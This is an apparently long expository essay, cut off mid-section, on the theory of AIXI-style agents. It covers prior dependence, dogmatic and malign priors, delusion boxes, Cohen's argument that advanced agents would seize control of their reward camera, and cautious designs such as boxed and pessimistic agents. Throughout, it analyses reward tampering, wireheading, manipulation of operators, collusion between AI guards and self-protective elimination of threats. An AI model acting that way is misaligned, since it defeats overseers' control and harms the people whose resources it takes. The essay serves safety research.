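In pure prediction, the choice matters less and less as data arrive. Any reference machine can run another machine's programs given a translator, so switching machines changes the length of the shortest program for a sequence by at most the length of a translator. Suppose that every program is deterministic and that the predictor always bets on the digit with more weight behind it. Each mistake then eliminates at least half of the remaining weight, but never the true program's share. If the true program is 30 bits long, its starting weight is 2⁻³⁰, so the predictor can make at most 30 mistakes. On a machine that needs a 100-bit translator, the maximum rises to 130.

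This guarantee has two weaknesses. It limits the number of mistakes but not when they happen, so a limit of 130 mistakes may not help someone who has only 100 digits to predict. Neth adds that the guarantee doesn't cover all computable approximations of Solomonoff induction, because they don't always converge on the same predictions. So anyone who answers the objection that the method is uncomputable by pointing to approximations can't then rely on convergence to answer the objection that it depends on the reference machine.

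### An agent that never finds out

The argument about mistakes assumes that data keep arriving whatever the predictor believes. But AIXI's beliefs determine its actions, which determine the data it gets. Laurent Orseau proved in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (2010) that this can make AIXI suboptimal in a certain sense.

Suppose an agent has a familiar action that yields a reward of 0.5 per step. Its prior gives a weight of 0.9 to a world where any deviation from that action yields 0 forever, and 0.1 to a world where any deviation yields 1 forever. The expected reward from deviating is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 per step, so the agent sticks to the familiar action. That action yields 0.5 in both worlds, so the agent's observations never change the weights. If the second world is the real one, the agent will get half the reward it could have had and never discover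 its mistake.

A longer lifetime doesn't make deviating worthwhile, because the agent can't go back to the familiar action afterwards. In the earlier example with two cycles left, it could go back to the safe action, so a failed gamble lost it only one cycle. Over 1,000 steps here, the familiar action yields a reward of 500, while deviating has an expected reward of 100. The agent would deviate only if the familiar action yielded less than 0.1 per step, or if the second world had a prior weight above 0.5.

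### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that AIXI itself can get stuck like this on almost any behaviour. They scale rewards, and the value of a course of action, to lie between 0 and 1. For any computable policy, any universal prior, and any number ε (epsilon) above 0, however small, they show that there is another universal prior, which they call dogmatic. Under the dogmatic prior, the policy's next action is the only optimal one as long as the agent has followed the policy so far and the expected value of continuing with it, under the original prior, is more than ε.

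This prior is constructed by adding one environment to the original mixture and giving it most of the weight. While the agent obeys the policy, the added environment produces percepts with the same probabilities as the original mixture. After the first disobedience, it gives a reward of 0 forever. If ε is 0.01, the added environment has a weight of about 0.99, and obeying never produces evidence against it. Disobeying is therefore worth less than 0.01, even if its expected rewards under the original mixture are perfect, while obeying is worth more than that. The new prior is still universal because every computable environment keeps some weight.

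A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *AIXI can be arbitrarily bad* described an AIXI that outputs "I am stupid" for a very long time because it believes that any other output leads to hell. Its owners could try to cure it by withholding reward, but an occasional accidental reward might be enough to keep it going. In Leike and Hutter's example, AIXI predicts digits and gets a reward of 1 for each correct answer. A dogmatic prior can make it follow a policy that gets only every third digit right, which is worse than tossing a coin. The threat of hell works only on an agent that cares about the future. An AIXI that considers only the next reward succeeds at this task, and Leike and Hutter call such an agent too "hedonistic" to be deterred.

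They also construct an "indifference prior", which makes every policy optimal for an AIXI with a fixed lifetime of *m* cycles and two possible actions. Every program on the corresponding reference machine has to start with a code of *m* digits, which determines for each cycle whether the agent's action is swapped for the other one. All codes are equally long, so they get equal weight. Whichever action the agent takes, the rest of the program is equally likely to receive either action, so the agent's choices don't affect its expected reward.

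Leike and Hutter accept that both reference machines are unnatural, but nobody has a good definition of a natural one. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to find one by considering how easily machines simulate each other, but found that the distribution he was looking for doesn't exist. Another idea is to require short translators to and from some ordinary machine. This wouldn't exclude the dogmatic prior. With ε at 0.01, its machine can run the ordinary machine's programs with at most 7 extra bits. The requirement also doesn't settle which machine is the ordinary one.

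Some commenters in the LessWrong discussion suspected that a language not chosen to cause the problem, such as C++, would avoid it, but admitted they had no proof. They may well be right. The theorem proves that bad universal priors exist, not that an engineer is likely to pick one by accident. But it does show that a prior can be universal and still not be good enough for an agent.

### What "optimal" and "intelligent" meant

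Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But Leike and Hutter proved that every policy meets this standard in the class of all computable environments.

To prove this, suppose that policy B beats policy A in this way. The two policies must then choose different actions after some history. A simple program can reproduce that history, then give a reward of 1 forever if the agent chooses A's action and 0 forever if it doesn't. A does better than B in this environment, so B doesn't beat A. The same argument applies when A does nothing, or when it always picks the worst move in chess.

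The Legg–Hutter measure, which Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007, was an attempt to define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The score of a policy π is

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\nu} w_\nu V_\nu^\pi$$

where *ν* runs through the computable environments, *w*ᵥ is the prior weight of each, and *V* is the value that the policy achieves there. The score is therefore a weighted average. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the measure and the agent use the same prior, because AIXI maximises exactly this average. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), describes the result as unsurprising for this reason. It also shows that "balanced Pareto optimality", another of the properties Hutter had proved, is the same thing as having the highest score.

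If the priors differ, almost anything can happen. Leike and Hutter proved three results, each of which holds for any margin above 0:

- For every version of the measure, some universal prior makes AIXI score within that margin of the lowest possible score.
- For every AIXI, some version of the measure gives it a score no higher than the margin, while the best policy comes within the margin of a perfect 1.
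- For every computable policy, including one that does nothing, some version of the measure puts it within the margin of the highest score.

The second result needs only one extra environment. Whatever AIXI's first action is, a program can give a reward of 0 forever after that action and 1 forever after any other. If this environment has 0.99 of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.01, and every policy that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99.

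Even without a strange prior, the measure can also give an agent that few people would call intelligent almost the same score as AIXI. It has to discount later rewards to keep the total finite, so the early cycles count most. If each reward counts for 90 per cent of the one before, everything after the first 44 cycles makes up less than 1 per cent of the total. A giant table that lists AIXI's action after every possible history of up to 44 cycles, and then repeats one action forever, therefore scores within 0.01 of AIXI.

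Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory", though it may still serve as a gold standard. Their conclusion carries more weight because it undermines optimality results that Hutter himself had published.

### Whether the caution is a fault

Wyeth thinks these results are natural and do little damage to the theory. A reference machine encodes some knowledge about the world, so a bad one encodes bad knowledge. An agent that believes an experiment could ruin it forever is right not to try it. Leike and Hutter confirm that AIXI still learns to predict the consequences of the actions it actually takes. Wyeth infers that people can correct AIXI's misconceptions by giving it a suitable history as data, instead of leaving it to discover everything on its own.

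In the worked example, an operator could easily correct the prior by overriding the agent once. The deviation yields a reward of 1, and the agent discards the world to which it had given a weight of 0.9. But if that world had been the real one, the override would have ruined the agent, so the operator has to know beforehand that overriding it is safe. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion raised a case that no safe lesson could correct, in which the prior gives a large weight to a world just like ours except that wonderful things happen if somebody blows up the sun.

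Making the agent explore more has a similar drawback. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp agent adds bursts of exploration to AIXI's planning. In every computable environment, and with any reference machine, the average gap between its value and the best achievable value shrinks to zero. This property is called weak asymptotic optimality, and Leike and Hutter (2017) describe it as the only known nontrivial and objective notion of optimality for such agents. But BayesExp has to take actions that it expects to be extremely dangerous or to greatly reduce its reward. It can also meet the standard by falling into a trap it can't escape, because the best achievable value is then low and easy to match.

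The choice of prior matters because an agent can make mistakes it can't undo. In a class of environments where it is always possible to get back to any situation, an agent that maximises expected reward approaches the best possible value if it keeps looking further ahead. In other environments, the agent's prior has to determine which risks are worth taking. Wyeth is right that AIXI reasons correctly from its beliefs, but in his reply he gives up the hope that AIXI could succeed without people choosing those beliefs well.

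### The malign prior argument

The dogmatic prior comes from a reference machine designed to cause trouble. In 2016, Paul Christiano argued that the universal prior might cause trouble even with an ordinary machine, because some of its short programs would contain intelligent beings who want to manipulate whoever uses it. Mark Xu restated the case in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020). The argument has roughly five premises:

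1. The universal prior penalises long programs but not slow ones, so a short program that simulates a whole universe for billions of years can have a high weight.
2. Some of these universes produce intelligent beings with goals and a great deal of computing power.
3. Some of those beings work out that people in other universes use the universal prior to make important decisions, and want to influence them.
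4. They can arrange part of their own universe so that a short program reading from it reproduces everything the predictor has seen so far.
5. Describing their universe, and where to read from it, takes about as few bits as describing the predictor's universe and the position of its sensors, or fewer.

If all five are true, the predictor gives much of its weight to programs whose next output the manipulators choose. The manipulators could supply accurate data for years and change it just before a decision they care about. The limit on the number of mistakes would not prevent this, because a single mistake at the right moment might be enough.

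Christiano retold the argument as a story in the discussion of *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*. He stressed that the attempt could add very little to the description's length. If a civilisation makes the attempt with a probability of only 1 per cent, specifying that it does so adds just 7 bits. His critic replied that the manipulators can't observe how a program extracts its output from their universe. Even a small machine might have 80 instructions, each of which writes a 0, writes a 1 or writes nothing, giving 3⁸⁰ possible rules, and intelligence wouldn't help the manipulators guess the right one. Christiano answered that they could ignore the rules they can't affect and act on many of the others at once, for example by building a quadrillion cameras or arranging clumps of matter the size of stars. An explanation without manipulators also takes many bits,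 because it has to single out one ordinary camera. The dispute depends on which description is shorter, and neither of them could calculate that.

In January 2025, Wyeth dismissed the argument. He complained that nobody had proved any of it, and that this branch of mathematics is much harder to intuit than people seem to think. He also thought that a universe of manipulators added complexity to ordinary physics. Wei Dai, another writer on LessWrong, replied that the manipulators don't need to be described separately. If their universe has the same laws as ours but different starting conditions, a program has to specify the laws, the starting conditions and a location, as the honest program does, and the manipulators evolve by themselves. If they run a trillion simulations of us, picking out one takes about 40 bits, but the combined weight of all trillion makes up for this.

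By April, Wyeth had partly changed his mind, as he explains in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025). Sam Eisenstat and others had persuaded him at a conference that Solomonoff induction makes a mistake which the manipulators could exploit. Its prior doesn't assume that it is running on a computer, so its data could just as well come from inside a star or a cloud of dust. The correct explanation therefore needs extra bits to specify that the data come from the sensors of a thinking machine. The manipulators would only imitate data that belong to decision-makers, so their explanation already implies most of that information and needs fewer extra bits.

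Wyeth still has many doubts about the argument. It requires the manipulators' universe to be simple and to produce life fairly early, since pointing to a very late moment takes many bits. Its inhabitants must care a great deal about influencing other universes, and must reason about predictors that use an uncomputable prior. Their hypothesis also loses weight as time passes without interference. Wyeth compares the argument to "I think, therefore God exists", and guesses that the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice.

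Wyeth had studied AIXI closely, yet he changed his view within three months because of a better explanation, without anyone proving a new theorem. This suggests that even a specialist's intuition about what an idealised agent would believe is weak evidence, whether that intuition is alarming or reassuring. It doesn't show that his later view is correct. His demand for proofs was reasonable, and it applies to his own guess too.

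### What holds for every reference machine

Some statements about AIXI are true whatever the reference machine, but they are weaker than the word "optimal" suggests:

| Statement | Does it hold for every reference machine? |
|---|---|
| AIXI takes the action with the highest expected reward according to its own prior. | Yes, by definition |
| Solomonoff induction makes a limited number of mistakes on any sequence that a program can print. | Yes, but the limit depends on the machine |
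| AIXI learns to predict the rewards of its own behaviour in any computable environment. | Yes, with probability 1 |
| AIXI is Pareto optimal among all computable environments. | Yes, and so is every other agent |
| AIXI learns what other behaviour would have earned. | No |
| AIXI predicts digits at least as well as a coin toss. | No, unless it considers only the next reward |
| AIXI has the highest Legg–Hutter score. | No, only if the measure uses AIXI's own prior |

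Warnings about AIXI also depend on the choice of prior. One warning is that AIXI would seize the device that issues its rewards, but this assumes that it expects to gain more reward by doing so. With a dogmatic prior in favour of sitting still, AIXI would leave the device alone for as long as sitting still yielded enough reward. Bensinger's claim that AIXI would not expect an anvil to kill it also depends on program length, and on some reference machines the programs that stop could be shorter than those that continue. Both arguments may still hold for every reference machine that an engineer would seriously consider. But people who make reassuring or alarming claims about what AIXI would do need to specify which reference machines they mean.

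## Rewards and values in AIXI-like models

Whatever its prior, AIXI maximises a number that somebody else has to supply. The critic in the 2015 exchange objected that this leaves out the hard question of what an AI should value. The formula works the same way whether or not the people who supply the number have a good answer. This was the critic's strongest point, and nobody has refuted it.

A defender can reply that leaving values out of AIXI let people state one kind of failure exactly. Let *W* be how good the world is by the operators' standards. AIXI fails the operators if the policy with the highest expected reward has a much lower expected *W* than another available policy. According to *Delusion Box*, a reference page on LessWrong, Yudkowsky argued early on that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, so its users could not rely on the channel to train it. His argument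 doesn't require a theory of what people value, because it applies to any *W* other than the reward itself.

### Four agents and a delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked which kinds of agent would fool themselves if they could. They placed an imaginary "delusion box" between the agent and the world. One part of each action affects the world as usual, and the other is a program that the box runs on the observation before the agent receives it. The box represents any way a real agent might control its own inputs, such as reprogramming the hardware that issues its rewards.

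Ring and Orseau compared four agents that learn and plan like AIXI but maximise different things:

| Agent | What it maximises | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The rewards in its observations | Yes, to set every reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal, defined by its observations, as early as possible | Yes, if faking the observations is quicker than earning them |
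| Prediction-seeking | The number of observations it predicts correctly | Yes, to replace the world with something trivial to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | How much it learns about its environment | Not consistently, because the box's output teaches it nothing new |

Let *P* be the probability that the reinforcement-learning agent assigns to having a delusion box, and *r* the average reward it expects if it has one and leaves it alone. Using the box is worth at least *P*, since it brings a reward of 1 if the box exists. Leaving it alone is worth at most *Pr* + (1 − *P*), even if the agent would get perfect rewards in a world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box once *P* exceeds 1/(2 − *r*), if not sooner. This threshold is two-thirds if *r* is 0.5 and about 91 per cent if *r* is 0.9.

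The goal-seeking agent may need much less confidence, because each step of delay halves the value of reaching its goal. Suppose honest work takes ten steps and faking the right observations takes five. Faking is then worth 32 times as much if the box exists, so the agent tries it as soon as *P* is above 1/32. Replacing a reward with a goal therefore does not remove the problem if the designers define the goal by what the agent observes. It can even make things worse, because the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents blind themselves, while the reinforcement-learning agent has to falsify only its reward and can still see the world.

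Ring and Orseau present most of these results as "statements" supported by "arguments", which are less rigorous than theorems and proofs. They assume that each agent has already explored enough to believe the box exists. Their argument about the knowledge-seeking agent covers a version that already knows its environment, and they expect the learning version to behave the same way. This agent does what its designers intended, which is only to learn, so it has no reason to avoid experiments that hurt people.

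An agent that fakes its own reward may still be dangerous, because it has a reason to protect itself. Ring and Orseau considered a simple case in which the environment can change the agent's code, but only by replacing it with a "simpleton" that always gives itself a reward of 0. If the original agent sets the delusion box to give a reward of 1, it collects full reward for as long as its code survives, so its best policy is the same as that of an agent built only to survive. Ring and Orseau suggest that a goal-seeking agent might look for a safe place to use the box, and that it could make a place safe by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats.

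### A perfect score and a camera

Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that even perfect rewards would not be enough to solve the problem. Cohen and Hutter summarise the argument in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* (The Conversation), and Cohen goes through its assumptions in the podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* (Hear This Idea).

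"Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward" describes a magic box that displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1, and is never wrong. A camera points at the box, and a program reads the number from the image and gives it to the agent as its reward. The agent doesn't know in advance how its actions affect its reward, so it has to form hypotheses about where the reward comes from. One hypothesis is that the reward equals the number on the box. Another is that it equals the number the camera sees. Since the two numbers have always matched, both hypotheses fit all the data.

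The agent can find out which is right by putting a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. It will then get the number on the paper as its reward, which refutes the box hypothesis. From then on it tries to keep a 1 in front of the camera forever. People might remove the paper, or an asteroid might hit the camera, so the agent always has a use for more energy and control. It would use any amount of energy, including what people need to grow food, to raise its chance of permanent full reward from 99.9999 to 99.99999 per cent, because nothing in its goal penalises energy use.

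Cohen uses six assumptions, and his own remarks suggest a case in which each would fail:

| Assumption | Where it fails |
|---|---|
| The agent guesses where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would. | Narrow tasks that require no such guesses |
| It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information. | A pessimistic agent that Cohen designed to violate this assumption |
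| It has no strong initial bias towards the box hypothesis. | A chess program, for which "winning brings reward" is far simpler than any theory about computers on Earth |
| Experiments cost it little. | An agent that cares only about its next few rewards |
| Some of its possible actions would let it take lasting control of its reward. | An agent in a sealed room that can only display text |
| An advanced enough agent beats a less capable opponent whenever it is possible to win. | An agent no more capable than the people opposing it |

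A calculation shows how the assumptions about planning, bias and the reward lost by testing work together. Suppose the agent gives the camera hypothesis a probability of 1 per cent. It gets a reward of 0.6 per step by honest work and could get 1 by controlling the camera. With 10,000 steps left, control would add 4,000 to its total if the camera hypothesis is true, so finding out has an expected value of about 40. The agent would therefore run a test that reduced its reward by 1. With 50 steps left, finding out is worth 0.2, so the agent doesn't run the test. A chess program that gave the camera hypothesis a probability of one in a billion wouldn't run it in either case.

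Two steps follow strictly from the set-up: data cannot change the odds between two hypotheses that predict the same data, and a reward that matches the number on the paper refutes the box hypothesis. The other steps depend on the assumptions, which Cohen defends as likely, not as proven. The last two assumptions have the least support, because they concern contests with agents more capable than any that exist. An experiment that people noticed would also work against the agent because, as Cohen points out, people would switch off an agent that misbehaved before it could stop them.

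Labelling some rewards as mistakes would not obviously help. If the operators press a button to mark a reward as false, a modified camera hypothesis still fits the evidence: the reward is "the number the camera sees, unless somebody presses the button". Cohen thinks that enough such complications might make an agent dismiss the camera hypothesis, and would like somebody to investigate. He is less hopeful about using other AI systems as guards. If they also maximise reward, a more capable agent can offer to take over the world and secure rewards for them all, and they have no reason to refuse.

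The argument partly accommodates the critic's complaint. Cohen dislikes the term "specification gaming", a common name for this sort of behaviour, because it suggests that designers could prevent the problem by specifying the reward more carefully. The agent ends up guarding a camera even though the magic box contains a complete and correct answer to what is good. Knowing what to value is therefore not enough, although it is still necessary.

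### Whether reward is a message

In July 2026, a group that includes Wyeth announced AIXI Labs, which uses variants of AIXI to model AI risks and safety measures and aims to apply what it learns to agents based on language models. A commenter on the announcement objected that AIXI solves the wrong problem, because people who train an AI use reward as a signal of the behaviour they want. An agent too weak to cheat at a simple computer game can harmlessly treat that signal as the goal, but one that maximises the signal in a more complicated setting has misunderstood it. The commenter was therefore not surprised that the agents in the 2022 argument go wrong, since they solve a problem in which "the reward never had to be an effective signal".

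The commenter thought the right model was an assistance game, in which a person and an AI both try to satisfy the person's preferences, but only the person knows what they are. The AI has to infer them from what the person does. Suppose somebody prefers either tea or coffee, with equal probability. An AI serves one drink a day for ten days and reads a feedback card after each. The right drink is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. An AI that doesn't tamper with the cards expects 0.5 on the first day and 1 on each of the other nine, or 9.5 in total. If it forges favourable cards, it learns nothing and expects only 5. An agent that maximised the number of favourable cards would forge them, because that guarantees ten.

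Cohen, Hutter and Osborne discussed assistance games, but the commenter found their treatment unconvincing. It pairs a learner of unlimited ability with the crudest possible communication from the person it assists. It also ranks hypotheses about what that person wants by a loose analogy with AIXI, an approach that does not solve the assistance game. And people still learn what others want, even though they know that everything they observe reaches them through their senses.

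Nobody in the discussion answered this objection directly. The best material for an answer is in Cohen's interview with Hear This Idea, where he discusses agents that infer goals from human behaviour. Such an agent might conclude that people act for their own benefit. But every action it has on record also put a record of human behaviour into the machine, so the agent might instead conclude that people act to produce those records. An agent that adopted this goal would take over the machine to keep the records coming. Cohen grants that an agent may find this idea easier to dismiss than the camera hypothesis.

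In the drinks example, suppose the AI assigns probability *w* to the person really wanting favourable cards. If the AI can forge only ten cards, forging is worth 5(1 − *w*) + 10*w*, which beats honest service only when *w* is above 0.9. If it can print a million cards, and each counts as much as a correct drink, forging wins once *w* is above about five in a million. So whether an assistance game protects the signal depends heavily on which preferences the designers allow and how much they let any one of them count.

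The commenter's model still has an important advantage. Good evidence should count against the idea that people act in order to create records, because that idea is usually false. For example, people go on making tea when the machine is unplugged. A good experiment confirms the camera hypothesis, however, because the camera does determine the reward.

But the agent needs to start with some assumption about how behaviour relates to preferences. Someone who walks to the station every morning may enjoy walking or may be saving the bus fare, and observing the same walk again will not show which. People understand one another partly because they are alike, but a universal prior has no bias towards human motives. Somebody still has to write the specification that the 2015 critic found missing, although the assistance game provides a place for it.

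The agent must also be unable to steer what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* calls a learning process "uninfluenceable" if the agent's actions cannot manipulate it, so that learning the goal resembles ordinary Bayesian updating. It cites the example of a program that is supposed to ask a user for a secret password. Because the program benefits when the user enters the correct password, it has an incentive to tell the user what it is.

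The objection is sound against AIXI as a model of the agent people want, but the 2022 argument still holds as a warning about agents that do maximise an observed reward over a long period. The commenter asked for a better demonstration, in which a series of agents each play the assistance game better than the one before, until one suddenly starts ignoring the signal as AIXI would. That would be much more relevant to the systems people are trying to build.

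### Replacing the reward with a utility function

If reward is the problem, a designer might remove it and tell AIXI directly what to value. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give the power-seeking that reward might encourage as one reason for trying. In their version, a utility function *u* assigns a number to each complete history of actions and percepts, and the agent follows the policy

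$$\pi^*=\arg\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[u(a_1e_1a_2e_2\ldots)\bigr]$$

where each *e* is a percept and the expectation uses AIXI's universal mixture of environments. The percepts no longer have to contain rewards. Ordinary AIXI is the special case in which *u* adds up rewards.

Wyeth and Hutter prove that a best policy exists if the utility function *u* is continuous, meaning roughly that histories which agree for long enough have nearly the same utility. The utility function in the earlier button example, which gives 1 − 1/*k* to an agent that presses the button in cycle *k*, is not continuous. Two histories can be identical for a billion cycles, yet one is worth almost 1 because the agent then presses the button, and the other is worth 0 because the agent never does.

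Utility functions also require deciding how to value histories that stop. Wyeth and Hutter suggest that the missing probability, which earlier researchers interpreted as the agent's chance of death, might instead represent ignorance about what comes next. They handle this ignorance with a Choquet integral, which here means assuming the worst possible continuation.

Whether stopping means death or ignorance can reverse what the agent does. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, action 1 is safe and gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but half the time the sequence stops before the reward arrives. The only possible rewards are 1 and 2, and the reward in cycle *t* is multiplied by 2 to the power of minus *t*. Always taking action 1 is worth 1 on either reading. If stopping means death, always taking action 2 is worth 2/3. If stopping means ignorance, the agent assumes the worst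 continuation, which still gives a reward of 1 in every remaining cycle, so always taking action 2 is worth 4/3. The two readings agree when the lowest possible reward is 0. Wyeth and Hutter don't claim that assuming the worst is justified, and they know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches the real chance of death.

Another danger is that expected utility may be undefined. Peter de Blanc proved in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2009) that, under certain assumptions, this is true for an agent that considers all computable environments and has an unbounded utility function. Longer programs have less weight, but the utility of the outcomes they can describe grows much faster than their weight shrinks. A 60-bit program that leads to 10¹⁰⁰ units of utility contributes about 10⁸² to the expected-utility sum, and somewhat longer programs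 contribute vastly more. With good and bad outcomes of this size, the sum never converges, and the agent has no basis for preferring one action to another.

The continuity condition avoids de Blanc's problem, because a continuous function on these histories cannot grow without limit. But it also excludes some goals that look simple. Soares's diamond maximiser cannot value every extra diamond equally if their number has no limit. Its designers would have to choose a maximum value and decide how slowly the total approaches it.

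A more basic difficulty is that *u* still applies to the agent's history and not to the world. A designer who wants diamonds has to define them by the percepts that diamonds would cause, and the delusion box can supply those percepts. An agent that stimulates its own reward is usually said to be "wireheading", after experiments in which rats did so through electrodes in their brains. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Bill Hibbard proposes calculating utility from the agent's learned model of its environment. An agent that knows it is looking at a fake picture would then assign the picture no utility. Hibbard admits that his method needs an accurate model, but points out that other agents need one too, and that mistakes about the world can be a more urgent danger than wireheading. Somebody must still identify the diamonds in a model that the agent has built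 for itself, which was the part Soares could not write.

Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, describe a remedy for a narrower problem, in which the agent rewrites the function that calculates its reward. Their agent judges every plan by its current reward function. Suppose that function gives 1 per diamond. Making ten diamonds scores 10, while rewriting the function to award 1,000 for doing nothing scores 0, because that plan produces no diamonds. However, if the current function counts diamonds through a camera, putting a photograph of 1,000 diamonds in front of it still scores 1,000. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) treats this input tampering as a separate problem that needs its own solution.

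### Agents that are cautious by design

Other designs keep the reward but limit what the agent gains by taking control of it. Cohen recommends building idealised agents that violate at least one of his six assumptions, and he has tried this.

One attempt, with Badri Vellambi and Hutter, was *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), which they revisited in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021). The agent and a human operator share a sealed room, where the operator reads the text the agent displays and gives it rewards. Opening the door ends the episode, and the agent maximises only the reward it gets before then. It can learn from earlier episodes without trying to increase its reward in later ones. Sometimes a human mentor chooses the actions, and the agent learns from their results.

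The performance guarantee is that, for any margin above 0, the agent's expected reward will with probability 1 fall short of its mentor's by more than that margin in only finitely many episodes. If the mentor's expected reward is 8 points per episode and the margin is 0.1, the agent's expected reward eventually stops falling below 7.9. The theorem sets no limit on how many episodes fall short before then, so there could be a million or more. The chance that the agent calls on the mentor also falls towards zero.

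The agent's data may fit a model in which events outside the room affect its reward, for example because somebody could later alter the recorded number. An agent that believed this might use the operator to influence the outside world. The design therefore penalises models that use more memory. For the safety guarantee, Cohen and colleagues assume that any accurate model of this dangerous kind needs more memory than the true one, and they examine the assumption in experiments. If it holds, the agent eventually learns that interfering with the outside world would gain it nothing, but until then safety depends on the room.

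Cohen thinks engineers could build a secure enough room, with sensors that end the episode if information might be leaking out. The agent could still manipulate the operator into giving it undeserved rewards, which Cohen calls bad but not a disaster. The agent would have no reason to plan anything for after the door opens. However, the operator might carry out a bad idea that the agent produced without intending harm. The design also limits the agent's usefulness, because one person has to understand everything it contributes.

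Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent can act in the world directly. It keeps a set of its most probable models and judges each plan by the lowest reward that any of them predicts. Suppose one model has a probability of 0.95 and another 0.05. They predict rewards of 0.9 and 0 for a new plan, and 0.6 and 0.5 for a familiar one. AIXI would average the rewards, weighted by probability, and choose the new plan, at 0.855 against 0.595. The pessimistic agent compares the worst cases, 0 and 0.5, and chooses the familiar plan. Its designers can make it less pessimistic by having it consider only enough models to cover 90 per cent of the probability. It then drops the unlikely model and chooses the new plan, as AIXI does. When every plan looks bad, the agent asks a mentor to act and learns from the result that some actions are safe.

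In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), Cohen and Hutter prove that this agent, if sufficiently pessimistic, will with a probability as close to 1 as the designers want not cause an event of a kind that has never happened before. This holds even if nobody listed that event as forbidden. They also prove that the agent's performance comes to match or exceed its mentor's, while it asks for help less and less. The safety proof relies on models in which something unprecedented leads to zero reward forever. Under the dogmatic prior, the same threat trapped AIXI in useless behaviour, but here the mentor can lead the agent out.

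Both results assume that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses, so the problems of embedded agents remain. The guarantee against new events does not rule out repeats of harmful events that have already happened, and it makes the mentor's conduct important. Cohen expects that the agent could outperform people by generalising from what it has seen, but the theorem guarantees only that it will eventually do at least as well as its mentor.

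AIXI Labs wants to develop practical versions of such agents. In his interview with Hear This Idea, Cohen described his own attempt to build one and said that "something's not working". He was more enthusiastic about RAMBO, a program by Marc Rigter and colleagues that trains two neural networks against each other. One learns to choose actions with a high reward, and the other learns a model of the world that fits the data but makes those actions turn out badly. Rigter's team tested it on learning from a fixed set of past data. Cohen thinks a much larger version might be both safe and more capable than people, but this has not been demonstrated.

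A simpler form of caution is to imitate people. Jessica Taylor's quantiliser imitates a person but picks only from the highest-reward fraction of what that person might do. If it uses the best tenth, it is at most ten times as likely as the person to take any given action, so things that people almost never do remain rare. Cohen points out that this protection depends on how accurate the imitation is. Suppose the imitator gives a disastrous action a probability of one in a million, only because it can't rule the action out. A quantiliser that uses the best trillionth may then choose that action every time, and is in effect an ordinary maximiser. Because no human being has ever taken over the world, Cohen would prefer people to ignore his own designs and use plain imitation.

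## Whether trained AI systems resemble AIXI

The leading AI companies don't build any of the agents described so far. They train a neural network to predict text, then adjust it with reinforcement learning. AIXI Labs nevertheless believes that agents which keep learning from reward over long periods converge towards some version of AIXI as they become more powerful. It admits that this claim needs more rigour, and that it isn't sure what path the agents would take or how close to AIXI they would get.

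A commenter on the group's announcement pointed out that the claim has two readings. It could mean that a mathematician can define a sequence of agents that converges to something like AIXI, which the commenter found plausible. It could also mean that the systems people train with today's popular methods converge to something like AIXI as they become more capable, which the commenter saw little reason to believe.

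The first reading is fairly safe to accept, since AIXI is the limit of its own approximations. The second reading extends conclusions about AIXI to trained systems, so it needs evidence about those systems. AIXI predicts, plans and pursues reward, and a trained system might resemble it in only one of these respects.

### How training on text can produce a Bayesian predictor

The case that trained AI systems resemble AIXI is strongest for prediction. A language model learns mostly by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. Its penalty for each token, called the log loss, is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave that token. The penalty is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2 and 3 bits for a probability of 1/8.

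Suppose half the training sequences come from a coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time, and half from a coin that lands heads 10 per cent of the time. Nobody tells the network which coin produced which sequence. Before the first toss, the best estimate of the chance of heads is 0.5. Among the sequences that start with heads, 90 per cent come from the first coin, so the chance of another head is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. After two heads, it is 0.89.

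A network with the lowest possible average log loss has to output these numbers, because they are the true frequencies in its training data. A Bayesian who started with equal confidence in the two coins would calculate the same numbers. The network therefore behaves as if it were weighing hypotheses, although nobody programmed it to do so and its weights no longer change.

In general, the best predictor is the mixture

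$$\xi(x)=\sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(x)$$

where each *ν* is a source of training data, *w*ᵥ is its share of the data, and *ν*(*x*) is the probability that it produces the sequence *x*. If the sources are all the computable ones and their shares follow the universal prior, this mixture is Solomonoff's predictor. The result assumes that the network is large enough to represent the mixture and that training finds the right weights.

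Researchers have tested the result on sources simple enough for an exact Bayesian calculation. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (2026), a review from Google DeepMind, describes networks that were trained on coin tosses and then matched the exact Bayesian predictor on new coins. Their internal states corresponded to running counts of heads and tails.

### Training on random programs

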